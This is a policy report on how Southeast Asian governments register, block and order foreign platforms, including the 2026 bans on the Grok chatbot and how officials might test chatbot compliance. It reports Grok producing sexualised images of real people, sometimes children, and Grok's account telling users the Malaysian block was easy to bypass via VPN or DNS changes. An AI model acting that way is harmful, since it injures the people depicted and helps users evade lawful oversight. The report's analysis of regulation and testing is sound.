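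In November 2025 the ministry sent letters to 25 more unregistered operators. VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia* lists them all, including OpenAI for ChatGPT, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Duolingo, three international hotel groups and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. About half of the 25 are Indonesian businesses. The ministry had already told Tempo in February 2023 that it would ask OpenAI to register if the company was targeting the Indonesian market (*Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations*, 2023).

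It is unclear whether OpenAI has registered as a PSE. In December 2025 Indonesia's tax office appointed the company to collect value-added tax, according to Direktorat Jenderal Pajak's *Pajak Digital Capai Rp44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025). VOI's *Netflix, PUBG to Shopee have reported PP TUNAS self-assessment* lists ChatGPT among the services that sent the communications ministry a self-assessment under Indonesia's child-protection rules for online platforms. Neither step amounts to registration, but both show that OpenAI deals with Indonesian authorities. If it is still unregistered, the ministry has been far more patient with it than with Wikimedia.

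Wikimedia received its letter on 14 November and asked for three extensions, according to Mardianti's *Indonesia threatens to block Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons access* (2026). From 25 February 2026 the ministry blocked the address that handles Wikimedia logins. People could read Wikipedia but could not log in or create an account, according to VOI's *Kemkomdigi Restricts Wikimedia Features because the Foundation Has Not Registered PSE* (2026). In April Wikimedia told the ministry that it had no representative in Indonesia, and the ministry gave it seven working days to register or have all its services blocked.

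Wikimedia then agreed after obtaining a written assurance that the government could not use the registration to moderate content or obtain data in ways that would undermine Wikimedia's model, according to The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia completes Indonesia registration under threat of ban* (2026). By 5 May the ministry was restoring access. The process took almost six months, compared with a few days for Steam, probably because Wikimedia had little revenue at risk in Indonesia and stronger objections of principle. The login block was better targeted than the 2022 blocks because it put pressure on the foundation without affecting most readers. Officials could try the same with a chatbot by blocking its login address.

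The ministry has continued to send letters. In July 2026 it threatened to block the fitness app Strava and 24 other operators, and in September it wrote to another 25. Seven operators, including the e-commerce company Shopify, were still unregistered on 28 September, and their new deadline was 1 October, according to CNN Indonesia's *7 PSE Tak Kunjung Daftar, Komdigi Beri Tenggat Waktu Hingga 1 Oktober* (2026).

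### Malaysia's licences for large platforms

Since January 2025, Malaysia has required any social media or messaging service with at least eight million users in the country to hold a licence under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. TikTok and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, obtained licences at the start. X and Google did not apply. X told the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), that it had fewer than eight million users in Malaysia, and Google questioned how the rules classified YouTube.

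Malaysia responded by treating every service above the threshold as licensed by law from 1 January 2026, whether or not its owner had applied. The Online Safety Act, which took effect the same day, requires licensed platforms to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, protect children, provide a way to report harm and write a safety plan, with penalties of up to RM10 million (about US$2.5 million).

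This removes a weakness in Indonesia's approach, because a company cannot avoid its duties by not filing a form. But the threshold applies only to social media and messaging, so it does not cover a chatbot with its own website. X also said it fell below the threshold. When Grok, the chatbot built into X, began producing sexual images of real people, MCMC relied on older law.

### The Grok bans

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, added an image generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content in 2025. Around the start of 2026, users of X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses.

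MCMC sent notices to X on 3 January 2026 and to xAI on 8 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). It demanded effective technical and moderation safeguards against images that break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the 1998 act, which forbids obscene online content (TechNode Global, 2026). MCMC found that X's replies of 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with how users could report images and did not address the risks in the tool's design, in a statement quoted by Malaysia's news agency, Bernama. On 9 January X also restricted image generation to paying users.

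Indonesia blocked Grok the next day under Article 9 of MR5, becoming the first country to do so. Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital space supervision, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornographic images from photographs of Indonesians (Ng and Tarigan 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia followed on 11 January. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated the "undressing" of people in photographs as a cybercrime (Trajano 2026, *Grok*). Its agencies based their technical assessment partly on Indonesia and Malaysia having already acted.

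| | Block began | Access restored | What the company supplied | What officials said about checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | An explanation and corrective actions | They had checked the safeguards and were satisfied |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Confirmation, after a meeting on 21 January, that new measures were in place | They would keep monitoring |
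| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, on conditions | A written commitment listing concrete steps | They would verify the measures continuously |

People in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok after both countries blocked it. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction covered Grok but not X, according to Bernama (2026). Blocking Grok's website therefore left its account accessible on X, where much of the abuse was taking place. The Guardian reported that the account was still answering users in both countries, and that one of its replies described the Malaysian block as "lightweight" and easy to bypass with a VPN or a change of DNS settings.

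### What officials checked before lifting the bans

The Philippine government made the clearest claim to have checked xAI's safeguards. Renato Paraiso, deputy executive director of the country's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, said "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place," according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). He did not describe the check, which took at most five days. A convincing check would have required submitting many photographs with differently worded requests, in Tagalog and English, from free and paid accounts.

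In Malaysia the assurance came mainly from X. MCMC lifted its restriction after the company confirmed that it had put the measures in place, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026), but MCMC did not specify what they were. Indonesia was more careful in its claims. Sabar called X's written commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry did not publish the commitment, so outsiders could not judge whether X was keeping it.

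Tests by Reuters journalists in early February gave reason for doubt. Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when the journalists told it that the person had not consented. The tests took place outside Southeast Asia, and Grok may have behaved differently within the region. But officials in Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila could have run the same kind of test with a few phones and volunteers' photographs, and published the results.

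### How much the bans achieved

X was under pressure from many governments at once. Regulators in the European Union, India and France were examining Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Ofcom (2026), the United Kingdom's online safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation on 12 January. As its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* sets out, Ofcom can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue and ask a court to order a block. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

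X had therefore announced its main fix before any Southeast Asian country restored access, and before the Philippine ban began. X had more to lose in Europe and the United States, so it probably did not make the change mainly for Indonesia and Malaysia. Their blocks may still have added to the pressure, because they came first and shifted the dispute from Grok's images to whether Grok could operate at all. X also said it would disable some kinds of image generation only where they were illegal, which gives governments with clear laws some influence over what X does in their countries.

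Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines can most plausibly claim credit for two concessions, the meetings with X and its written commitment. None of the three has shown that it alone could have forced a change to the model, because none had to try.

### Objections to these powers

Critics of MR5 accept that governments may act against images like Grok's, but they object that the same powers can silence lawful speech. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil-society groups, argues in *GNI Expresses Concerns About and Calls on Indonesia to Reconsider the 'MR5'* that the regulation covers far too many services and requires them to register before Indonesians may use them. RightThisMinute's *Wikimedia Indonesia* reports that Yovantra Arief, director of the Indonesian media watchdog Remotivi, pointed out that millions of websites technically have to register and asked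 why the ministry had punished only Wikimedia. Officials who can choose among so many offenders can easily use the rule against those they dislike.

Critics also object to the vague definitions of prohibited content. In June 2025, several X accounts that had criticised the government received notices that their posts broke Indonesian law, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026). The ministry can use a system called SAMAN to order platforms to remove content within 4 to 24 hours, and can fine them up to Rp500 million (about US$29,000) per item. Masgustian, a researcher at Universitas Gadjah Mada, told Global Voices that even government agencies define "harmful content" differently. The vagueness threatens free speech and also makes compliance difficult, since engineers cannot build a filter for content that officials have not defined.

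Access to data worries critics most. After the large demonstrations of August 2025, the ministry asked platforms for data on people who earned money from livestreams, according to Alia Yofira, a researcher at the technology and human rights group Purplecode. In October the government briefly suspended TikTok's registration because the company had not handed over all the requested data. Chatbot conversations can be more revealing than livestreams, because people ask about their health, debts and politics. A provider that registers must name a contact person in Indonesia, whom the police can pressure.

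Sabar replied that registration protects the public and gives companies legal protection, and that the ministry prefers persuasion to punishment. The minister, Meutya Hafid, defended registration as a matter of fairness between local and foreign companies, according to RRI's *Following Indonesian Regulations, Wikimedia Finally Enters the PSE Registration* (2026). Fairness is a good reason to make foreign companies register, but it does not address the concern about data. The ministry's written assurance to Wikimedia did, but only for that organisation. If the ministry is willing to make such a promise to one organisation, it could write the same limits into MR5 for everyone.

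The case for the Grok bans is stronger than the case for the registration rule as a whole. The images had identifiable victims, and officials gave reasons that anyone could check on X. Trajano argues that the three governments acted out of concern for digital safety and rights rather than religious conservatism, and drew on their experience of blocking gambling and pornography. She also warns that separate national bans can drive users to less regulated services and leave people unprotected in countries with the weakest safeguards.

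### Which steps of enforcement blocking supplies

Blocking is an inexpensive way for a government to penalize a company, even one with no office or bank account in the country. MR5 provides the legal authority for a block, and a registered company has someone in Indonesia to receive letters. A government does not learn how a model behaves by blocking it, but officials in the Grok case needed little technical knowledge because users were posting the images in public.

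Indonesia's removal orders are poorly suited to chatbots. A ministry requesting removal must attach a screenshot and a specific link, which works for a post but not for a chatbot that writes a new answer every time. The ministry therefore has to rely on the general duty in Article 9 and threaten to block the whole service. To get a block over prohibited content lifted, an operator submits a screenshot and a link to prove that the material is gone, but these don't show what a chatbot will produce for the next user.

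These powers would be harder to use against the chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to people with dengue symptoms than they were against Grok. MR5 clearly covers the chatbot's provider. Article 8 allows sanctions against a registered company that breaks the law in a ministry's own sector, so the health ministry could ask for a block, but it would first have to identify a health law that bad advice from software breaks. After the PayPal episode, the communications ministry would probably hesitate to cut off every user over one wrong answer.

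## Vietnam's pressure on foreign platforms

Indonesia has used blocks mostly to make foreign companies register. Vietnam has achieved the harder task of getting Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which have few or no staff in the country, to take down most of what its officials ask them to. It has done so through a series of cybersecurity and internet rules, backed by state-owned telecoms companies that can slow or block a foreign service.

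### The 2018 Cybersecurity Law and Decree 53

The National Assembly passed Vietnam's first Cybersecurity Law on 12 June 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019, according to The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Cybersecurity*. The law required companies to remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a request from the authorities and to give the police user information on request. Foreign companies that handled Vietnamese users' data also had to store it in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there.

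Decree 53 of 2022 narrowed the last duty. According to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2022), a foreign company had to store data locally and open an office only if it met three conditions. It had to work in a listed sector, such as social networks, messaging or online games; someone had to have used its service to break the cybersecurity law; and it had to have ignored or resisted a written request for help from the cybersecurity police. It then had 12 months from a written demand to comply, according to RHTLaw Asia, another law firm. If it still refused, officials could suspend an information system or withdraw a domain name, but these penalties have little effect on a company whose servers and .com address are abroad.

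A company that complied with police requests never had to open an office in Vietnam. The threat of having to rent premises, hire staff and move data gave foreign companies a reason to cooperate from abroad.

### Decree 147 and the 100,000-visit threshold

Decree 147 has been in force since 25 December 2024. According to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam introduces additional requirements relating to provision of information and internet services*, its main duties apply to a foreign service that rents data storage in Vietnam or averages at least 100,000 visits a month from Vietnam over six months. These duties apply whether or not the company has refused to cooperate, and they include notifying the government that the service operates in Vietnam.

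Social networks must verify each user by Vietnamese phone number or identity number, and only verified users may post, comment or livestream. Companies had 90 days to verify existing accounts, according to the legal database Thu Vien Phap Luat (2024). They must remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a request and suspend accounts that break the rules five times in 30 days, as VietNamNet's *Vietnam requires Facebook, Google to remove illegal content in 24 hours* reported. Platforms must also let officials use their internal search engines to find content, according to *Vietnam's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025) by ITIF, a US technology think tank.

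If a foreign service refuses, the ministries can order internet providers and hosting companies in Vietnam to block it (KPMG, 2025). Vietnamese social networks are easier to punish because they need a licence once they have 10,000 visits a month. The authorities revoked 65 such licences in the first half of 2026.

### The 2025 law and its decrees

The National Assembly replaced the 2018 Cybersecurity Law on 10 December 2025, the day it passed the AI Law, and the new law took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 25 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) keeps the 24-hour limit for removing content but shortens it to six hours in emergencies that threaten national security. Companies must hand over user information within 24 hours, or within three hours if national security or someone's life is at risk, and the police can request it by email or telephone. Article 14 also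 requires companies to look for prohibited content themselves.

The new law again requires foreign companies that process Vietnamese users' data to store it in Vietnam and open an office there. Decree 333, issued on 19 August 2026, sets out the details, and Decree 327 sets the penalty. According to *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms* (Bach Duong, 2026), the authorities are to block foreign services that have no local office, don't store data locally, refuse to remove content or fail to provide data for investigations. The police can also request that payment accounts receiving money from illegal activity be suspended.

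Fines matter much less. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) caps fines for cybersecurity violations at VND 200 million for an organisation, less than US$8,000. The one exception that could hurt an AI company is the fine for breaking the rules on sending personal data abroad, which can reach 5 per cent of an organisation's previous year's revenue. A foreign chatbot usually processes its users' questions on servers abroad, and many of those questions contain personal data, so the largest fine Vietnam could impose on a frontier provider may be for where it sends data rather than for how its model behaves.

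### The Facebook slowdown of 2020

Facebook gave in to pressure from the Vietnamese government before Decrees 53 and 147 existed. It kept copies of popular content on cache servers in Vietnam so that the data didn't have to cross undersea cables for every view. In February and March 2020 the government made internet providers, most of which it owns or tightly controls, take these servers offline, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other sites slowed down because the extra traffic overloaded the international cables.

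The slowdown lasted about seven weeks and often made Facebook unusable. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook Under Fire For Helping Vietnam Censor Content*, a Facebook employee told reporters that the company saw it as pressure to comply with more takedown orders. The state telecoms company VNPT said publicly that it was working to fix the problem. A source told Reuters that the telecoms companies turned the servers back on once Facebook had committed to restricting more content (*Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic, say sources*, 2020).

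Slowing Facebook was subtler than an Indonesian block, which sends users to a warning page from the ministry. Users got no explanation, and many probably blamed Facebook or their connection. There was also no published order for Facebook to challenge in public. But for this method to work, the state must be able to instruct telecoms companies quietly, and it works best on services that send a lot of video and pictures.

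### The Telegram block of 2025

Vietnam acted more openly against the messaging app Telegram. In May 2025 the telecommunications department of the Ministry of Science and Technology told internet providers to block it and to report back by 2 June. The department was acting for the police, who said 68 per cent of the 9,600 Telegram channels and groups in Vietnam broke the law, through fraud, drug dealing and, in some cases, suspected terrorism. Officials also complained that Telegram would not share data on users under criminal investigation.

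Telegram said it was surprised and had answered Vietnam's legal requests on time. The blocking order was dated 21 May, before the 27 May deadline in a notice Telegram had received about registering its service.

Even by the police's own figures, about 3,000 of the channels and groups were lawful, and the order covered them too. It also removed the incentive that had worked on Facebook, which could get normal service back within weeks by agreeing to a specific demand. A block is more useful as a threat than as a lasting measure, because a company that has already lost its Vietnamese users has less reason to comply.

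### What the compliance rates measure

Foreign platforms complied with more than 94 per cent of official requests to block or remove content in the first half of 2026, according to the agency that supervises online information. Anh Quân (2026) reported this combined rate in *Facebook, TikTok tăng cường xử lý vi phạm nội dung*, along with separate totals for Meta, TikTok and Google's YouTube.

| Company | Accounts, pages or channels blocked | Single items removed | Other details |
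|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 63 | 2,147 | Includes 17 items on Threads, its first cooperation with Vietnam |
| TikTok | 440 | 275 | Also removed 10 audio files linked to about 115,000 videos |
| YouTube | 18 | 545 | The blocked channels held almost 13,000 videos |

TikTok also cut its response time from between 24 and 48 hours to between 3 and 12.

The rate shows how often companies do what this agency asks, which is evidence of Vietnam's influence over firms it cannot easily fine. It is a poor measure of how much unlawful material remains online, because officials choose which requests are counted. They could raise the rate by dropping requests that companies tend to refuse. They also have a target in mind, since ITIF reports that under Decree 147 platforms are expected to remove over 90 per cent of flagged content.

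The numbers are also small. Meta's 2,147 items come to about twelve a day on services that tens of millions of Vietnamese use. One request may block a YouTube channel with hundreds of videos while another removes a single comment, so the percentage of requests fulfilled doesn't measure how much of the content was removed. The rate also doesn't show whether the posts were unlawful, how soon someone reposted them, or whether the company deleted them or only hid them from users in Vietnam.

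### Criticism and replies

Critics object most to what the authorities count as unlawful. Prohibited content under the 2025 law includes insults to leaders, calls for boycotts that harm a business, and information that damages the state's reputation. Alam (2026) reported in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* that in June 2026 the police fined someone the equivalent of US$285 over joke pictures of rice exploding into popcorn during a heatwave. An administrator of a pro-Palestinian Facebook page told her that the law makes people police themselves.

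Kian Vesteinsson of the US nonprofit Freedom House told Alam that such short deadlines encourage platforms to remove too much, because their staff have little time to judge whether a post breaks the law. He also warned of very large fines. Decree 330, issued two days after the article appeared, capped the cybersecurity fines at a trivial sum for a large platform, but his point still holds because the platform can lose access to the whole country. When Decree 147 took effect, the activist Dang Thi Hue had predicted that officials would use it to suppress people with different views, according to The Jakarta Post's *Sweeping Vietnam internet law comes into force* (2024).

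In defending its 2020 decision, Facebook called free expression a fundamental human right but said it had acted "to ensure our services remain available and usable" in Vietnam. A source told Reuters that the company would not comply with every request. People in Vietnam kept a service on which they could still say a good deal. But Facebook's reasoning sets no obvious limit on its concessions, because the government can repeat the threat whenever it wants more.

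The government presents the rules as protection against crime. Viet Nam News' *Law on Cybersecurity provides important legal foundation* describes the 24-hour limit as important for stopping fraud and online scams. The Ministry of Public Security says it has struggled to supervise foreign services because they did not have to keep data in Vietnam for investigators. Scams are a serious problem, and fast removal helps their victims. But the public sent Vietnam's centre for fake news and harmful information 1,287 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 58 concerned financial fraud and 850 concerned "harmful" information. These figures suggest that fraud is a small part of the centre's work, but they are not conclusive, since people may report fraud to the police instead.

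Decree 333 requires written approval from a "competent person" before the police use measures such as removal requests, but that person need not be a judge. Not requiring a judge's approval will matter more if the rules come to apply to chatbots, since people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook.

### Whether these rules cover a chatbot

Decree 147 probably covers foreign chatbots more clearly than the AI Law does. It defines cross-border provision as supplying information or online content services from abroad to users in Vietnam, which seems to include ChatGPT. A popular chatbot would easily pass the decree's threshold of 100,000 visits a month.

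The 2025 Cybersecurity Law is harder to apply. Article 25 covers companies that provide services on telecommunications networks, on the internet, or as "value-added services in cyberspace". *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (Government of Vietnam, 2026) defines these terms by reference to telecommunications law and content services on mobile networks, so a lawyer could argue that they don't cover a chatbot website. Article 7 of the law prohibits using AI to impersonate someone's face or voice illegally, or to create banned information. But the clause seems aimed at the person using the tool, and it is unclear whether a provider "creates" banned information when its model writes some in reply to a user.

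Such doubts would probably not stop the ministry, since it acted without a specific rule about cache servers in 2020. But taking cache servers offline would affect a chatbot less, because the model writes each answer when the user asks, so there is no stored copy to remove, and a text reply is tiny compared with a video. Telecoms companies would have to delay or block the connection itself.

### What an order to a chatbot provider would say

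Vietnam's removal orders have the same weakness against chatbots as Indonesia's, because deleting one answer does not change what the chatbot generates for the next person who asks.

Maps are a good test of Vietnam's ability to enforce its rules on foreign chatbots. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits inaccurate or incomplete maps of Vietnam, and the government insists that maps include the Paracel and Spratly islands, which China also claims. If a foreign chatbot often drew Vietnam without the islands, an order to its provider would have to specify how the chatbot should behave in the future.

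| What the provider changes | How officials could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a post (for comparison) | Open the link | Someone reposts it |
| Adds a filter that stops certain questions or replies | Ask in many wordings and languages | Rewording gets past it, and it stops lawful requests |
| Instructs the model to refuse, or to give a set answer | Ask repeatedly and count the failures | The model sometimes disregards instructions |
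| Trains the model further on corrected examples | Run the same tests, including through the API | Slow, affects other countries, and a new version may undo it |

A provider could add a filter or rewrite the model's instructions within the law's 24-hour deadline, but further training would probably take longer. The quickest fix would be to refuse every request for a map of Vietnam, including one for a pupil's geography homework. This is the over-removal that Vesteinsson described, and it is worse with a chatbot because a blanket refusal also blocks future requests.

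A workable order would have to be much more detailed than a removal request. It might require that any map of Vietnam generated for a user in the country, whether requested in Vietnamese or English, show both island groups, and that no more than 1 per cent of the ministry's test requests fail. It would also have to cover other apps that use the same model, since a filter on the provider's own chatbot doesn't change what a Vietnamese start-up receives through the API.

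### How officials could tell whether the provider obeyed

Decree 330 makes the agency that imposes a penalty responsible for checking that the offender has carried it out, and lets the agency ask for a written report and supporting documents. This is a reasonable way to check that a company has deleted files, but to check a chatbot, officials would have to ask it questions.

Officials would also have to request many maps. If the chatbot draws 300 and all are correct, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would be wrong, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of tests. If users asked for 50,000 maps a month, up to 500 could still be wrong. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, officials would need about 3,000 correct maps in a row. These estimates hold only if the test requests resemble what real users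 ask.

The Chinese government already expects tests of this type. Under a 2024 technical standard for generative AI, a chatbot should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The second threshold prevents a provider from passing by refusing everything. Vietnam publishes no similar measure of wrongful removals by platforms, and a wrongly removed post counts towards the compliance rate like any other.

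Officials would need to test from ordinary accounts, since a provider could give better answers to accounts it knew belonged to the ministry. If chatbots had to verify users by phone number, as social networks do, officials would find this harder and might have to borrow volunteers' phones.

A chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to people with dengue symptoms would be harder to correct than one that draws bad maps. Careless medical advice does not fit well into the Cybersecurity Law's categories, which cover insults, deliberate falsehoods and threats to order, so the health ministry would probably have to rely on the accident rules in the AI Law. Filtering out the word "ibuprofen" would also remove correct warnings not to take it. Someone with medical training would have to read the replies, or at least a sample of those that software had flagged.

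## Singapore's legal orders to online platforms

Singapore gets foreign platforms to act mainly by sending them written orders under five laws, which set out what an order may require and what happens to a company that ignores it. Lawmakers wrote all five with published content in mind, and officials have used them mostly against posts, advertisements, accounts and websites.

| Law | What triggers action | Who must act | Deadline | Highest fine for a company |
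|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online falsehoods law (POFMA), 2019 | A false statement of fact, if an order is in the public interest | The author, a platform or internet providers | Set in each order | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day |
| Online safety codes, from 2023 | The regulator designates a service | Six social media services and five app stores | Continuous duties and a yearly report | S$1 million |
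| Online Criminal Harms Act, 2023 | Suspected crime, or a need to prevent listed crimes | The author, a platform, app stores or internet providers | Set in each order | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day |
| Election deepfake ban, 2024 | A realistic fake of a candidate during a campaign | The publisher, a platform or internet providers | Set in each order | S$1 million |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, 2025 | Reason to suspect that someone has suffered a listed harm | The person responsible, a group's administrator or a platform | Set in each order | S$500,000, plus S$50,000 a day |

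One million Singapore dollars is a little under US$800,000.

### Correction orders under POFMA

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) took effect in October 2019. Any minister can order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers an order to be in the public interest. The POFMA Office, which is part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media regulator, then sends out the order.

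The usual order leaves the original text up but requires the author to add a notice saying that the statement is false or linking to the government's account of the facts. If the falsehood spread on a platform, a "targeted" order can make the platform show the notice to every user who saw it. A "general" order makes a service show the notice to all its users in Singapore. In May 2021, for example, the government made Facebook and Twitter tell their users that there was no "Singapore variant" of the coronavirus.

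The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases since the law began. Officials issued 146 ordinary correction orders, 39 targeted ones and 5 general ones in these cases. They have never used their powers to make an author remove a falsehood, make a platform disable a single post, or restrict accounts. About 55 per cent of the cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned COVID-19.

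The POFMA Office does not publish a compliance rate, but it does publish how often officials ordered a website blocked. By the time they had issued 190 correction orders, officials had told internet providers to block a website five times. They have since cancelled one of those blocks and lifted another. The blocked sites include those of Lawyers for Liberty, a Malaysian human rights group, in 2020, and the news site Asia Sentinel and the Australian academic site East Asia Forum, both in 2023. All three were foreign publishers with little business in Singapore to protect. Singapore has not blocked a major platform under POFMA.

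A minister can also declare a site or page a "declared online location" if, within six months, it has carried at least three falsehoods that were the subject of POFMA orders. The owner must then warn visitors about the declaration and may not carry paid content. The POFMA Office lists 27 such locations, of which 16 have expired. Officials have three times ordered a platform to block a location whose owner ignored these rules. Under one of these orders, Facebook blocked the page of the States Times Review, an anti-government site run from Australia, for users in Singapore in February 2020, but complained that the order was disproportionate.

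### Ministers as judges of truth

Human rights groups have objected to POFMA since before it passed because it lets a minister decide what is false, even when the statement criticises the minister's own department. Opposition politicians were among the first to receive orders, in late 2019. A recipient must post the correction straight away, and can go to the High Court only after asking the minister to reconsider.

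The government has replied that the law covers facts rather than opinions, that the courts have the final say, and that readers can see both versions and decide for themselves. The record supports the last point, since every order to an author so far has been for a correction. The argument about the courts is weaker in practice. The opposition Singapore Democratic Party received its orders in December 2019, but the Court of Appeal did not rule on its challenge until October 2021, long after the corrections had taken effect. Cutting off a site's paid content is harsher than adding a notice, because a small publisher may depend on the income from it.

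POFMA is still milder than Vietnam's removal rules. But the objection to POFMA would be stronger if ministers applied it to chatbots, because an order about how a chatbot describes government policy could affect many private conversations.

### Safety codes for designated services

Since February 2023, IMDA has been able to order services to disable access for users in Singapore to "egregious" content, including child sexual abuse material and incitement to terrorism, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to set up online safety commission in first half of 2026*. IMDA can also write codes of practice for services it designates. It has designated Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and the local forum HardwareZone. Koh (2026) explains in *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* that these services must moderate content, let users report harmful posts and keep harmful advertisements away from children.

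Each service reports to IMDA every year, and IMDA publishes its own assessment. For the first assessment, released in February 2025, IMDA staff reported harmful posts and timed the responses. Most services took five days or more on average, longer than their own reports had suggested. None of the three governments that blocked Grok has published a similar test.

A second code has, since March 2025, required the app stores of Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Samsung to review apps for harmful content and keep children from downloading unsuitable ones. Of all these instruments, this code probably comes closest to regulating generative AI services, because people download chatbots from these stores. But its duties fall on the stores, and they don't apply when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser.

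### Orders to Meta, Apple and Google over scams

The police enforce the Online Criminal Harms Act. If they reasonably suspect that a post, account or website is being used to further a listed crime, they can order it removed or blocked. For scams, they need less evidence and can act on signs that someone is preparing one.

Singapore's authorities can also send a designated service an "implementation directive", which requires the company to change how the service works. This is the closest these laws come to an order to change an AI product. The first directive went to Meta on 24 September 2025 because scammers were using photographs and videos of senior officials in fake Facebook advertisements and pages, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). The police had disrupted about 2,000 of these between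 June 2024 and June 2025.

The directive gave Meta six days to introduce stronger facial recognition measures in Singapore and prioritize reports from users there. Meta was already taking steps against impersonation in other countries, so the police were largely asking it to do more of what it already knew how to do.

After the first directive to Meta, scams impersonating the listed officials fell, but scammers switched to impersonating people who weren't on the list, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). The police noticed the gap because they kept counting scams, and they issued a second directive on 27 January 2026 to cover more people. An AI provider could also comply with an order only for the specific cases it lists.

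Singapore issued directives to Apple and Google on 24 November 2025, giving them six days to comply. Scammers had been posing as government agencies on the two companies' messaging services, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

*Criminal cybercontent* (2026) reports that scam cases involving designated services fell by 36.5 per cent, from 31,184 in 2024 to 19,787 in 2025. The services belong to Meta, Carousell, Telegram, WeChat and TikTok. The first directive can explain only a small part of the fall, since it applied to one kind of scam on Facebook in the last three months of 2025. Codes of practice under the same law had been in force since 2024, and banks and telecoms companies were tightening their own checks.

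### The ban on election deepfakes

In October 2024 Parliament banned realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising from the day an election is formally called until polls close. The ban covers content that uses AI or simpler editing to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, if some viewers would reasonably believe it. The official in charge of the election can order whoever published the fake, a platform or internet providers to remove or block it. A candidate can ask for this by declaring that the content is false. Knowingly making a false declaration is an offence.

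The ban first applied in the general election of May 2025. In the campaign's best-known order to a platform, IMDA told Meta to block several Facebook posts by foreigners, under an older rule that forbids foreigners to publish election advertising.

The ban applies to publishing a fake, including by sharing it. It does not require a company to prevent its image generator from making convincing fakes of candidates. Officials can therefore act against each copy that appears online, but the generator can still produce more.

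### The Online Safety Commission

The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026 under the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act. It handles complaints from individual victims. The Act lists 13 harms, and the commission started with five: online harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's identity information to harm them), stalking, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and child abuse images. According to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), victims of harassment or stalking must report to the platform and wait 24 hours before going to the commission, while victims of the other three harms can go to the commission directly.

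The commissioner can issue an order with only a reason to suspect that harm has occurred. The order may tell the person responsible to stop, or tell a platform to disable the material or restrict an account. If a platform refuses, the commission can have internet providers block it and app stores stop offering its app, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex* (2026). Refusing is also a crime. Under the Bill, a company could be fined up to S$500,000, plus S$50,000 for each further day, according to The Straits Times' *Online Safety Commission* (2025). Victims and recipients of orders can ask the commissioner to reconsider, and then appeal to an independent panel for S$200.

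Victims can also enforce part of the Act themselves by suing a platform that does not take reasonable steps after they send it a formal notice. Twelve services have fixed deadlines (Chee, 2026, *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms*): six hours for the clearest cases of intimate or child abuse images, 24 hours for other cases involving such images, and 48 hours for harassment, doxxing and stalking. The law minister, Edwin Tong, called these deadlines a starting point and said the government would work with platforms to shorten them. In image cases, the court awards at least S$5,000 per image, though according to Singapore Law Watch, a platform's liability is capped at S$500,000 per case.

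The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months. AsiaOne's *'It's not a numbers thing'* (2026) reports that it had resolved over 90 per cent of "eligible" ones, while Sardar's *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (2026) gives the same figure for reports referred to platforms. Neither gives the number of eligible or referred reports, so the rate could cover most of the 500 or only a small part of them. Tong warned against judging the commission by the number of cases it resolves, since he wants platforms to deal with more of them before victims need the commission's help.

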